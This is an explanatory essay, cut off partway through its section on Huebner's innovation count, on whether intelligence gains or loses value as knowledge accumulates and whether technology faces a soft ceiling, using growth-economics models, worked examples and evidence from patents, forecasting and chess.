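# Does intelligence become more or less valuable as knowledge accumulates, and is there a soft ceiling on technology?

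## What it means for intelligence to gain or lose value

The value of intelligence is what more or better thinking adds to the results people care about, such as new techniques, cures, output and sound decisions. It depends partly on what economists call the stock of knowledge, the discoveries and techniques each generation inherits, which keeps growing. Some writers expect this growth to make intelligence less valuable, because earlier thinkers have already made the easy discoveries and left the expensive or unpredictable ones. Others expect it to make intelligence more valuable, because a larger stock offers more to combine and comes with a larger economy in which to use the results. A related claim is that technology as a whole is nearing a "soft ceiling", a level past which each improvement requires so many resources that progress slows without ever quite stopping.

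Fritz Machlup's *The Supply of Inventors and Inventions* (1962) describes two schools of thought on whether past inventions make new ones easier or harder. The "acceleration school" held that they make invention easier, because each new idea can combine with all the existing ones, so the number of possible combinations grows far faster than the number of ideas. The "retardation school" held that invention gets harder, because technology can only improve so far. The extreme version of this view is that every invention leaves one fewer to make.

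Machlup, an economist at Princeton, saw no reason in advance to think the possibilities of technology were either narrow or endless, and he thought the observed periods of speed-up or slowdown were too brief to settle the question. Over the previous hundred years, recognised authorities had repeatedly announced the end of important invention, including before the car, electrification, radio and nuclear power. They found their largest audiences during depressions. Those who predicted ever-faster invention had not done much better, since nobody had shown that invention was rising relative to the number of people doing it.

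Machlup's more useful contribution was to separate two questions. The first is whether, at a given date and with a given stock of knowledge, each added researcher brings as many inventions as the last. The second is whether a fixed number of researchers invents more or less as the years pass. Machlup called the first a matter of the shape of the production function and the second a matter of its shift. On any given day, all researchers draw on the same knowledge and the same list of known problems, so past some number they start to duplicate one another's work, and several reach similar solutions at nearly the same time. Returns to extra effort can therefore diminish at every moment even if invention is getting easier over the years. Machlup used this distinction to defend the acceleration school. He granted that inventing seemed to take more and more man-hours, but argued that this might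 only mean society was trying to achieve too much in a short time.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, raised the question again in different terms in October 2024. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what powerful AI might do for the world, he wrote that "we should be talking about the marginal returns to intelligence". He uses "intelligence" to mean general problem-solving ability, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He wants people to ask of any task, "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" He found it equally implausible that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and that it would add very little because other things, such as missing data and the speed of the physical world, limit progress.

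Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, quantifies Amodei's phrase as the percentage by which the rate of progress rises when machines become one per cent more productive at the research tasks they already perform. In his model this number never exceeds one, and it falls as the machines improve. But he calculates it with the outcome held at its present level, so his result applies only to Machlup's first question. Most talk of "diminishing returns to intelligence" likewise concerns the effect of adding more thinking to the world as it stands, not whether a given amount of thinking becomes more or less useful as knowledge accumulates.

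### Four quantities under one name

Amodei borrows an example from economics to explain marginal returns. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots helps little once there are no planes left for them to fly. Extended slightly, the example helps distinguish four things people mean by the value of intelligence.

An air force cannot fly without pilots, so their total value is the value of the whole force. The marginal return is what one more pilot adds, which is close to nothing if every plane already has a crew. The ability premium is how many more missions an excellent pilot completes than a mediocre one in the same seat. A shortage of planes can reduce the marginal return to almost nothing while raising the ability premium, because it matters more who gets each seat. The market price is the wage, which falls if flying schools double their output, even though pilots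 fly as well as before.

Thinking works the same way. A civilisation can depend on it entirely and still gain little from one more thinker, or gain little from one more average thinker but a great deal from a better one. Price is the most misleading of the four as evidence. In a competitive market, the price of an hour's thinking roughly follows its marginal return at the quantity on sale, so it falls when supply grows, even if new knowledge has made each hour more useful. Inferring the effect of accumulating knowledge from wages or AI prices therefore requires first accounting for the change in supply.

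Research also differs from a competitive market. Machlup thought that the pay of scholars and inventors bore little relation to the social value of their work, and that part of it was surplus, since some would have worked for less. He cited a poll of 710 inventors in which 193 gave love of inventing as a motive and only 167 gave financial gain.

### The idea production function

Growth economists compress Machlup's second question into one exponent. Write A for the stock of knowledge and R for research input, which one can picture as the number of researchers adjusted for how good they are. The idea production function then gives the speed at which knowledge grows:

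dA/dt = δ·R·A^φ

Here δ is a constant and φ (phi) determines how existing knowledge affects the search for more. Charles Jones (2021) describes two cases in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. When φ is above 0, past discoveries make researchers more productive, as the acceleration school believed. When φ is below 0, past discoveries make the next one harder. Economists often call this "fishing out", because the easiest fish in a pond are caught first. Jones also raises R to a power λ to allow for duplicated work. When λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers at one moment less than doubles the ideas they produce. So λ represents Machlup's shape and φ represents his shift. The rest of this discussion sets λ to 1.

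Keep R constant, and the equation has simple solutions. For φ = 1, knowledge grows exponentially. For φ = 0 it grows along a straight line, by the same amount each year. For φ = −1 it follows a square root, A = √(A₀² + 2δRt), where A₀ is the starting stock, and so it rises ever more slowly. (Above 1 the solution reaches infinity at a finite date, which hardly anyone takes literally.)

The cost of progress comes from the same equation. Rearranged, it reads R·dt = A^(−φ)·dA/δ, and the left side is the research spent on a small step forward. Adding up the steps from A to 2A gives a total research bill of

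A^(1−φ) · (2^(1−φ) − 1) / (δ(1−φ)).

The next doubling starts from 2A instead of A. Putting 2A into the formula multiplies the bill by 2^(1−φ), whatever the starting point. (At φ = 1 the formula breaks down, but the direct sum gives the same bill, ln 2/δ, every time.)

| φ | Knowledge over time, with constant research | Cost of each doubling, relative to the last | Knowledge added by one more unit of research, as A grows | The same, as a percentage of A |
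|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exponential | 1 | rises | constant |
| ½ | square of time | 1.4 | rises | falls |
| 0 | straight line | 2 | constant | falls |
| −1 | square root of time | 4 | falls | falls |

In the row for φ = ½, one more researcher adds more knowledge than a researcher of the same ability would have added a century earlier, but raises the total by a smaller percentage. Someone counting discoveries and someone measuring growth rates would therefore correctly report opposite trends. Jones estimates φ at roughly −2 for the American economy as a whole, which is low enough for the return to fall by both measures.

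A φ below 1 slows the growth of knowledge, steeply if it is far below, but sets no upper bound. At φ = −1, multiplying knowledge a hundredfold takes a finite amount of research, about 3,300 times as much as the first doubling took. Fernald and Jones (2014) point out in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* that knowledge can even grow exponentially at a steady rate if research effort keeps growing. The growth rate of knowledge then settles at the growth rate of research divided by 1 − φ. With φ at −1, research that grows 4% a year sustains knowledge growth of 2% a year.

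The equation simplifies by treating better thinking as more thinking, so an abler researcher counts as several ordinary ones. Machlup wrote that it would sound preposterous to say that five hours of a Mr Doakes equal one hour of Edison, though he allowed that such an equivalence might help in abstract argument. Charles Jones doubts that improving the quality of researchers could substitute for increasing their number, at least when the researchers are human. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive, twenty years of schooling raise everybody to a higher level once, but they do not make each generation better than the last indefinitely.

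### Soft ceilings and hard limits

"Soft ceiling" has no standard definition. The most useful sense is a level beyond which further progress takes steeply increasing effort, so technology advances more slowly without reaching an absolute limit. A hard limit is one that no amount of effort can pass. Amodei's examples include the speed of light and the minimum energy a computer needs to erase one bit.

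Mathematically, a hard limit is a finite level of A at which research stops yielding anything. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) illustrates this with the logistic curve, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K. While A is small, the second term hardly matters and growth looks exponential. Near K, the second term cancels the first and A flattens. Ord's A is the capability of AI systems, while this report's is a civilisation's knowledge, but the algebra is the same. In both cases, an observer on the early part of the curve has no way to foresee K.

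A power law such as A^φ, by contrast, has no special level. The research effort required rises by the same factor with each doubling of A, so, as Ord notes, diminishing returns of this form cannot stop growth by themselves. Someone who says technology is *nearing* a soft ceiling must therefore mean that the required effort will rise more steeply around some particular level, which amounts to saying that φ will fall, not just that it is low.

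That may well happen. Fernald and Jones regard the power law as a convenience, and they sketch several futures consistent with the same past. Ideas might go on getting harder to find at the present rate. The curve might turn upward, so that discovery becomes easier. It might move in waves, one for each "general purpose technology" (one that many industries build on, such as electricity or computing). Or research might become easier for a while and then yield nothing, because no ideas remain. Past data, however good, can't show which of these will happen, so trend lines alone are weak evidence for or against a ceiling.

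Whether a ceiling counts as "soft" is also a matter of degree. At φ = −9, each doubling of knowledge would take 1,024 times as much research as the last, and research growing at 4% a year would produce knowledge growth of 0.4%. Some people would call that a ceiling and others slow growth, so it makes sense to compare how fast the required research rises with how fast research effort can plausibly grow. The answer also depends on how broadly the technology is defined. Ord observes that the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. In that case, silicon's limit would be a hard ceiling for silicon chips but a soft one for computing, because a different kind of hardware could exceed it, though developing that hardware would be slow and expensive.

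### Why both sides can be right about ability

Suppose a problem takes k consecutive steps, all of which must succeed, and a thinker's ability sets the chance of success at each step. A less able thinker succeeds at each step with probability 0.90, and a more able one with probability 0.95. Their chances of solving the whole problem are 0.90^k and 0.95^k.

| Steps (k) | Less able | Abler | Difference | Ratio |
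|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 1.3 |
| 13 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.077 | 0.07 | 15 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 223 |

If people solve the short problems first, k rises as knowledge accumulates. A sponsor who pays for one attempt raises the chance of success by 18 percentage points by hiring the abler thinker at five steps, but by only 7 at fifty. The sponsor is measuring the marginal return to ability, and might reasonably conclude from its fall that ability has become less valuable. A historian who looks at who solved the fifty-step problems is measuring the ability premium. If both kinds of thinker made equal numbers of attempts, the historian finds that the abler ones produced about fifteen of every sixteen solutions, and concludes that ability matters more than ever.

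The difference grows until k reaches about 13 and then declines, because nearly everyone solves easy problems and nearly everyone fails at very hard ones. The difference also leaves out what a solution is worth. If solving a fifty-step problem pays more than about 2.6 times as much as solving a five-step one, the sponsor gains more money from ability on the fifty-step problem.

The ratio assumes that one mistake anywhere ruins the attempt. If the thinker can instead notice a failed step and repeat it, fifty steps take about 56 tries at a success rate of 0.90 per step and about 53 at 0.95, and the advantage stays at 6% however long the chain becomes. So in this toy model, the advantage of greater ability grows rapidly with the length of the chain only when errors stay hidden until the end. Even then, fifteen attempts by less able thinkers produce as many solutions, on average, as one attempt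 by an abler thinker, so the extra ability matters only if each attempt takes substantial resources.

### The choice of scale

An increase in ability or results often has no definite size, although the discussion so far has assumed that it does. Ord argues that even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, it would still be unclear which numbers to assign to the ranks.

His example is chess, where programs' Elo ratings have risen along a roughly straight line. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. On the standard scale, 400 points multiply those odds by ten, so linear progress in Elo is exponential progress in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. One can add a third scale, the probability of winning. Leaving draws aside, a program that starts level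 with its opponent and gains 400 points three times goes from 50% to 91%, then to 99%, then to 99.9%. Each gain is the same size in Elo and multiplies the odds by ten, but it adds less to the probability of winning than the gain before it.

Whether there is a ceiling can likewise depend on the measure. Ord compares two measures of reliability: the share of answers a system gets right, which can't exceed 100%, and the average time it runs before making a mistake, which goes to infinity as that share approaches 100%. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of only 0.9 percentage points on the first measure but a tenfold gain on the second. Which measure matters depends on the use. The improvement is trivial for a quiz, but it decides whether a system completes a long chain of steps like the one above.

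Even φ depends on the scale used to measure knowledge. If φ = −1, knowledge grows as the square root of time, and each discovery makes the next one harder. But if we measure knowledge by A² instead of A, it grows linearly, φ is 0, and discoveries no longer appear to get harder, even though the discoveries themselves are the same. Economists avoid this problem by tying A to something observable, usually total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. That gives φ a definite value, at least as far as output statistics capture what people gain from new knowledge. Intelligence has no comparable measure, so a claim that it brings diminishing returns is incomplete without units for both the extra ability and what that ability produces.

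## The case that better thinking buys less as knowledge grows

### Cheap discoveries first, and more to learn before making any

The simplest reason to expect thinking to lose value is that researchers can usually tell which experiments are cheap and try those first, an effect known as fishing out. A chemist with only a bench and a spirit lamp makes the discoveries that this equipment allows. Her successors may be just as clever and still find less per year, because the remaining discoveries need better equipment.

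Benjamin Jones, the Northwestern University economist who put a number on Amodei's phrase, gives a second reason, which would hold even if ideas never ran short. Each generation has to learn its way to the frontier of knowledge, and the distance grows. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither of them really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did, so it took several people to turn Hoff's idea into an invention.

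Jones turned this into a model, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2009. Each area of application, such as aircraft or drugs, rests on a circle of foundational knowledge. The total amount of knowledge on the circle, called its depth D, grows with technology as A^m. (The letters here differ from Jones's to avoid confusion with φ and θ.) A newcomer chooses an area, a starting point on its circle and a breadth b, which is the fraction of the circle she will master. She learns b·D, at a cost that rises as (b·D)^c.

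Once trained, she has ideas at a rate proportional to A^f · b^s. The exponent f is negative if ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows, which is ordinary fishing out, and positive if they get easier to find. The exponent s measures how much breadth helps her, for instance by giving her more to combine. She has fewer new ideas if many others share her specialty. Carrying out an idea takes knowledge from the whole circle, so someone who covers a quarter of it needs three colleagues.

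Newcomers pick the breadth that maximises their lifetime income. Jones shows that they then spend a constant share of that income on education, whatever the area and whatever the generation. Incomes grow in proportion to A, so (b·D)^c must grow in proportion to A as well, which makes b proportional to A^(1/c − m). If m is greater than 1/c, breadth shrinks: people study more than their predecessors did and still master a smaller part of their field. Putting this back into the rate of ideas gives the exponent that an economist would measure:

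φ = f − s·(m − 1/c)

Suppose there is no fishing out (f = 0), and take s = 1, m = 1 and c = 2. When knowledge quadruples, a newcomer learns twice as much as her predecessor but covers half as much of the circle, and teams double in size. Measured φ is −½, although ideas are no harder to find for someone who knows the whole field. Jones allows that his mechanism may explain the apparent fishing out, or may slow research in addition to it.

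The model predicts that, over time, inventors will make their first inventions later in life, specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams. More surprisingly, it predicts that at any given date, inventors in deep fields, which take longer to learn, will be more specialised and work in larger teams than inventors in other fields, but will start no later. This is because people avoid a field that is slow to learn until weaker competition there makes up for the difficulty. Incomes then even out across fields, and equal incomes justify equal amounts of education.

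Jones tested this on American patents, using inventors' names from 1975 to 1999.

| Measure | Change over time | Differences between fields |
|---|---|---|
| Age at first patent | up 0.66 years per decade | about 29 in 31 of 36 fields |
| Chance that a solo inventor switches field between patents | down about 6% per decade | lower where a patent builds on more earlier patents |
| Inventors per patent | from 1.73 to 2.33 | from 1.41 (amusement devices) to 2.91 (drugs) |

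Team size rose in all 36 fields, and the chance of switching fell in 34 of them. The age figures are the weakest. Jones obtained birth dates by matching names and postcodes against a public-records website. He found a unique match for 56,281 of 224,152 inventors, and he warns that they are not a random sample. Teams might also have grown for reasons unrelated to learning, such as cheaper communication, but that wouldn't explain why, among patents of the same period, those with a deeper tree of earlier patents behind them (the patents they cite, the patents those cite, and so on) have larger teams. Jones also found that large teams cite slightly less, so the pattern doesn't arise simply because large teams cite more.

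In a 2025 *Nature* study of the "pivot penalty", Hill and colleagues measured how far each new paper or patent was from its creators' earlier work and compared that distance with its later impact. Jones (2026) describes the results in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve: the further creators moved from their earlier work, the less impact the new work had. This decline was steeper in the 1990s than in the 1970s, and steeper again in the 2010s, as one would expect if expertise has become narrower and harder to apply in other fields. Some of the penalty may instead arise because researchers whose work is going badly have more reason to try something new, but it is less obvious why that would make the decline steeper over time.

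One objection is that new knowledge often replaces old knowledge instead of adding to it. The essay *against the burden of knowledge* cites astronomy. Ptolemy's followers had to master an elaborate system of circles moving on circles, but the step from Copernicus's circular orbits to ellipses required none of it. Symbolic algebra and modern chemistry also made earlier learning unnecessary. In the model's terms, such a revolution lowers D while A rises. These revolutions do happen, but Jones's figures suggest that between 1975 and 1999 they didn't happen often enough to stop the burden growing in most fields.

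The better reply is that the burden falls on human learners. A language model trained on all the text its makers could collect knows something about the whole circle. In the formula, a thinker whose b stays at 1 loses nothing to narrowness, so φ goes back up to f. In the numerical example, φ rises from −½ to 0, and each doubling of knowledge then takes twice as much research as the last instead of 2.8 times as much. Jones makes the same point in his talk by picturing researchers walking down a corridor of closed doors. Each can search only the doors near her own expertise, while an AI can look along the whole corridor at little cost per question. His example is GNoME, a Google DeepMind program that proposed about ten times as many stable materials as people already knew of.

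He adds that choosing a door is often only the beginning of research. Someone can also read about every field without gaining an expert's judgement about which combinations are worth trying, and there are far too many to try them all. Still, the burden of knowledge is an odd argument for the falling value of intelligence in general. It explains why a mind that learns slowly and dies after a few decades gets less done as knowledge accumulates, but the same mechanism makes a mind without those limits more valuable. Fishing out affects both kinds of mind, because machines also have to run the expensive experiments.

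### Looking the answer up

People use much of their intelligence to work out what they don't know, but once someone has worked something out and written it down, the next person only needs to find it. A navigator in 1780 needed mathematical skill to work out his longitude from the position of the moon, while anyone with a phone can now read it off a screen. If knowledge keeps accumulating, people will be able to look up the answers to more and more questions, and on each of those questions a brilliant thinker loses the advantage over an ordinary one.

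On the Dwarkesh Podcast, François Chollet, an AI researcher known for designing tests of machine intelligence, described intelligence as the ability to adapt to things one has not been prepared for, and contrasted it with reciting what one has seen before. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why this difference should matter in practice. He argued that if an AI has already seen everything that people need to do, it can do everything that people can do, whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. Patel was defending language models, but his question is also an argument that intelligence adds little once memory is large enough.

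How much it leaves depends on how far the remaining questions lie from the answers already known. Carnehl and Schneider's *A Quest for Knowledge* (2021), an economics paper, models this distance directly. In the model, all questions are connected, so researchers learn something about neighbouring questions from each answer. A researcher can take up any question without waiting for someone to answer another one first. She chooses an area, how novel a question to ask and how intensively to search. How hard the answer is to find depends on what people already know and on how novel her question is, and the intensity of her search determines her chance of success.

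A small example shows what this implies for ability. Suppose questions lie along a line and the answer drifts at random from each question to the next, so that the best guess at distance x from the last known answer has a typical error of √x. A researcher searches a range on either side of the best guess and succeeds if the answer lies inside it. The less able researcher can search 1 unit either way, and the more able one can search 2.

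| Distance from known answer (x) | Less able succeeds | Abler succeeds | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 2.0 |

Ability makes almost no difference close to a known answer. Further out, the abler researcher is at most twice as likely to succeed, whereas in the earlier example of a chain of steps the ratio grew without limit. As with the chain, greater ability raises the chance of success most in the middle of the range.

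A question halfway between two known answers is easier than one equally far beyond the last known answer, because there is evidence on both sides. If the two answers are L apart, the variance of the best guess (the square of its typical error) is L/4 at the midpoint, compared with L/2 at the same distance beyond the last answer. Answering the midpoint question halves the largest remaining variance on either side, so ability loses value as researchers fill gaps. A discovery beyond the last known answer moves the edge outward, but the questions just past the new edge are as uncertain as those just past the old one were, so ability does not lose value there in the same way.

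So the argument from lookup holds for any fixed list of questions, but people move on to new ones. Nobody now pays a mathematician to find a ship's longitude, and the people who would have done it work on other problems. The ability premium on each old question can fall towards zero while the premium on current questions stays the same. Whether the premium on current questions holds up depends on how much research fills gaps in existing knowledge and how much goes beyond its edge. In Carnehl and Schneider's model, the researcher chooses between them.

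Retrieval also takes some thought. A doctor with a complete medical library must still recognise which page describes the patient, and a larger library contains more pages that nearly fit. Good search tools reduce that work, but a tool that reliably finds the right page for an unfamiliar case is already doing much of what people mean by diagnosis.

### Chollet's rounder ball

Both arguments so far concern the problems that remain to be solved, but Chollet has also argued that intelligence itself has a limit. In a series of posts in March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes in his newsletter Noahpinion, he objected to treating intelligence as a quantity like height, which can increase indefinitely. He called it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". On this view, making a mind more intelligent is like making a ball rounder. Once the ball is very nearly a sphere, further polishing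 achieves little.

The ratio measures how efficiently a system turns experience into usable general models. A more intelligent system needs fewer examples before it can cope with a new situation. There must be an optimum, because a set of observations contains a limited amount of information and no reasoner can extract more than that. In theory, an ideal learner would use Solomonoff induction, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, which means considering every computable explanation of the data and giving more weight to the simpler ones. No real machine can do this, but it defines the best possible learner exactly.

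How much better reasoning could add depends on how close people already are to the bound on what can be extracted from the evidence. A perfect reasoner with the same evidence could extract only a quarter more than people if they already extract 80% of what it offers, but five times as much if they extract 20%. Chollet concedes that even clever individuals have not reached the bound, and that machines will have faster processing, larger working memories and perfect recall. But he thinks people can mostly get those advantages from external tools.

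Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces Chollet's summary of an older essay. According to the summary, human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in civilisation, and is currently limited by the environment. If so, each generation gets closer to the bound by inheriting better notation, instruments and software, even if its brains don't improve. Improving the brain itself would then add less and less.

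In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell accepts that there is a bound but disputes what tools can do. A notebook can store five hundred variables, but it doesn't help its owner consider more than about seven at once, so a pattern that exists only in the combination of all five hundred stays invisible. Towell's example is protein folding. A protein's shape depends on the simultaneous interaction of all its parts, and biologists with supercomputers worked on the problem for decades before DeepMind's program AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes.

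Protein folding is a strong example, though Chollet has an answer to it. People built AlphaFold, trained it on structures that other people had determined in laboratories, and now use it much as they use a microscope. If AlphaFold counts as one of humanity's tools, then humanity with its tools solved protein folding. But if AI is among the tools, the claim that people with tools are near the optimum doesn't imply that AI will add little. It would imply that only if it meant people with the tools they had before AI, and protein folding counts against that version of the claim.

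Towell also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method outperforms all others on every possible problem. He infers that evolution made human minds well-rounded only in the abilities it tested, such as keeping track of a few allies or planning a few steps ahead. The theorem alone doesn't prove this, because it averages over all conceivable problems. Most of those have no pattern, and a mind could do badly on them and still be close to the best for the world as it is.

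Test scores don't settle the matter either. In Chollet's favour, Towell cites ARC, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed to measure learning from few examples. People scored about 85%, and AI systems at the time scored much lower. That gap has since closed on the original version of the test, where the ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's model ("Claude Opus 5", July 2026). But the score doesn't measure how much experience the model needed to reach it. A model that solves the puzzles after training on a large part of everything ever written may still convert experience into skill less efficiently than a child does.

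An older argument that added intelligence brings little is based on chess programs' Elo ratings. A January 2018 post by Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP, observed that the ratings had risen in a straight line over thirty years, while computing power and chess algorithms had both improved exponentially. If designing better machines works the same way, so that intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it will grow barely faster than linearly. Ord's point about the choice of scale weakens the comparison. A bigger problem for Chollet's argument is that the line shows no sign of bending. Chess programs kept improving after they passed the best human players, so in chess at least, people were nowhere near the limit of ability.

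A bound on the ratio also doesn't limit how fast thinkers can run or how many there can be. Windows on Theory's *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), a reply to Chollet's older essay, argued that simulating even average people would speed up discovery if there were more of them and they ran faster. Smith, who thinks Chollet may be right about individual minds, likewise expects large gains from machines that people can copy at will. Even if Chollet is right about the ability premium, then, the marginal return to more thinking of the present quality could remain high, provided the additional thinkers have something to observe.

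### Noise, chaos and forecasting

Clifford Sosin, another writer whom Noahpinion quotes, describes human knowledge as sparse facts, with reasoning filling the space between them. In coding and mathematics, that space is smooth and people can check the results, so better reasoning can achieve a lot. But most of the world, he argues, consists of complex systems in which reasoning cannot replace direct observation.

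Chaos is the clearest case. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so two starting points too close to tell apart lead to quite different outcomes. Let e be the error in measuring the present, and let errors double every τ days. After t days the error is e·2^(t/τ), and a forecast stays useful until this reaches some tolerable size E. The range of the forecast is therefore

T = τ · log₂(E/e).

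Making the measurement ten times as precise extends the forecast's range by τ · log₂10, or about 3.3τ, whatever the precision was before. If errors double every two days, that is 6.6 days. A thousandfold improvement adds about 20 days, and adding a full month takes an improvement of about 33,000 times. A cleverer forecaster who makes better use of the same instruments has in effect reduced the measurement error e, so her range also increases only by the logarithm of the improvement.

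This limit is mathematical, so no ingenuity can get around it in a system that really behaves this way, but it restricts us less than it seems to. If instruments become ten times as precise every twenty years, the range grows by 6.6 days every twenty years. That is steady progress, and an extra week's warning of a storm might be very valuable. Averages also often remain predictable long after details have become unpredictable. Everyone knows that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though nobody can forecast the weather there on a given day next July. And people often want to control a system more than they want to predict it. Someone balancing a broom on her palm doesn't know which way it would fall, but she can keep it upright by watching it and correcting each small error before it grows, which takes quick observation and very little foresight.

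In human affairs, the corresponding limit is irreducible error, the forecasting error that no reasoner could remove with the information available. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this error is large in many of the areas where people have the greatest hopes and fears about AI, and that human performance there is already close to the limit. They regard chess, where machines far outperform people, as one of relatively few exceptions. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools.

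As a field's knowledge grows and its forecasters make smaller errors, better thinking can improve their forecasts by less. The Brier score, the usual measure of forecast accuracy, illustrates this. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Suppose the available evidence justifies a probability of exactly 70%. A perfect forecaster says 70% and scores 0.21 on average, while someone who knows nothing says 50% and scores 0.25. A forecaster who says 60% scores 0.22, which is already three quarters of the improvement that any intelligence could achieve. Because the penalty grows with the square of the error, halving that forecaster's error from ten points to five would remove three quarters of the remaining gap.

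However, the limit depends on the information available. A forecaster who thinks to check shipping records or local newspapers may find enough evidence to justify a forecast of 90% instead of 70%, which lowers the best possible average score from 0.21 to 0.09. Knowing what to look for takes intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore strongest when everyone has already seen the useful information, as in a heavily polled election, and weaker when that information is scattered in places few people have looked.

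Their prediction can be tested, and there is already some evidence against it. In 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament, which at least makes it hard to argue that machines forecast worse than capable people. Whether the win refutes the prediction depends on how we read "meaningfully", because a tournament ranks forecasters, and near the limit a small difference in skill can decide the order. On a set of 100 independent questions of the kind just described, a forecaster who always says 60% would beat a perfect forecaster about 12% of the time by luck, and even when the perfect forecaster wins, her average margin is tiny.

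The Cup's questions range over current affairs and resolve within months, so an overall win doesn't show how the AI did on geopolitics alone. Finishing ahead of individual entrants also doesn't show that the AI would beat a trained team. A more direct test would compare the AI with such a team's pooled forecast on several hundred geopolitical questions, and would report the difference in scores as well as the winner.

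## The case for a soft ceiling on technology

Technological progress could slow even if thinkers kept getting better, because there may be only so many things worth building at a price people will pay. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner tried to measure how many remain. He distinguished a physical limit on technology, such as the impossibility of perpetual motion, from an economic one. A canal across the continental United States is physically possible, for example, but would cost far more than it is worth. Huebner thought technology would reach the economic limit first.

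### Huebner's count

Huebner took the 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a chronicle by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans that lists 8,583 important events in science and technology. He divided the number of events each year by world population and called the result the rate of innovation. He reasoned that this rate should rise exponentially if technology has no limit, because each generation has more to build on, and should otherwise follow a bell curve that peaks when technology is halfway to its limit. In his data the rate rose until the nineteenth century and fell through the twentieth, despite better education and the invention of the computer. The twentieth century still had more events than the nineteenth, but population grew faster than the number of events.

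Because a growing population distorts the bell, Huebner fitted a modified version to the yearly data from 1453 to 2003:

r = k₁ · P^k₂ · exp(−k₃ · [P^k₂ · (t − μ)]²)

Here r is the number of events per year per billion people, P is world population in billions and t is the year. The best fit had k₁ = 15.11, k₂ = 0.3078, k₃ = 0.00001732 and μ = 1832. Multiplying r by P gives the number of events in a year, and the sum over all years is finite. Huebner took that sum to be the economic limit of technology. By this estimate, the world had reached 85% of the limit in 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038.

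Putting approximate populations into his formula gives these values:

| Year | Population (billions) | Events per year per billion people | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.4 | 16 | 23 |
| 1950 | 2.5 | 13 | 33 |
| 1980 | 4.4 | 9 | 41 |
| 2004 | 6.4 | 5 | 34 |
| 2024 | 8.1 | 3 | 23 |

So Huebner's forecast implies that eight billion people in 2024 would produce no more important developments in total than 1.4 billion did in 1873, which is a stronger claim than a decline per person.

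The 85% is also a share of events, regardless of their importance. If 7,198 events make up 85% of the total, about 1,300 remain. A new source of energy would count as one of them, and so would a routine space flight. The chronicle has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. Huebner argued that such entries made his estimate conservative, since deleting minor improvements would make the recent decline steeper. But they also show how much the estimate depends on which events two chroniclers chose to record.

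A worse problem is that Huebner's limit comes from his choice of curve. Any bell curve encloses a finite area, so fitting one to the data yields a finite total whether or not technology has a limit. Suppose the world produced 35 important developments a year forever. The rate per head would fall as population grew, as the rate in his data does, but the total would grow without limit. His counts are evidence against a rate per head that rises exponentially, the only alternative he tested, but they don't distinguish a ceiling from constant yearly output divided among more people.

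### The critics, and what happened next

Several futurists responded in the *New Scientist* article *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005). Ray Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of accelerating technological change, called the list of events arbitrary. A 2012 comparison by Woodley, cited in the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?*, provides some evidence against that charge. It found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's numbers and those in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*, an inventory compiled for a different purpose. But Murray's inventory stops at 1950, so it can't confirm the later decline, on which the 85% figure largely depends.

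John Smart, of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, accepted the decline but thought innovation was becoming less visible. A modern car's design, supply chain and assembly involve a great deal of computation, but hardly anyone regards each improvement as an invention. Huebner replied that anything the people who chronicle technology don't notice is probably minor. That seems too quick, because thousands of small improvements can add up to a very large one even if no history book mentions any of them.

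Theodore Modis, a Swiss physicist, agreed with Huebner that exponential change can't last. But he thought the world was at the peak of its rate of change, with as much change ahead as behind. That puts technology at about half of its limit, compared with Huebner's estimate of 85%, though both men expected a symmetrical rise and fall.

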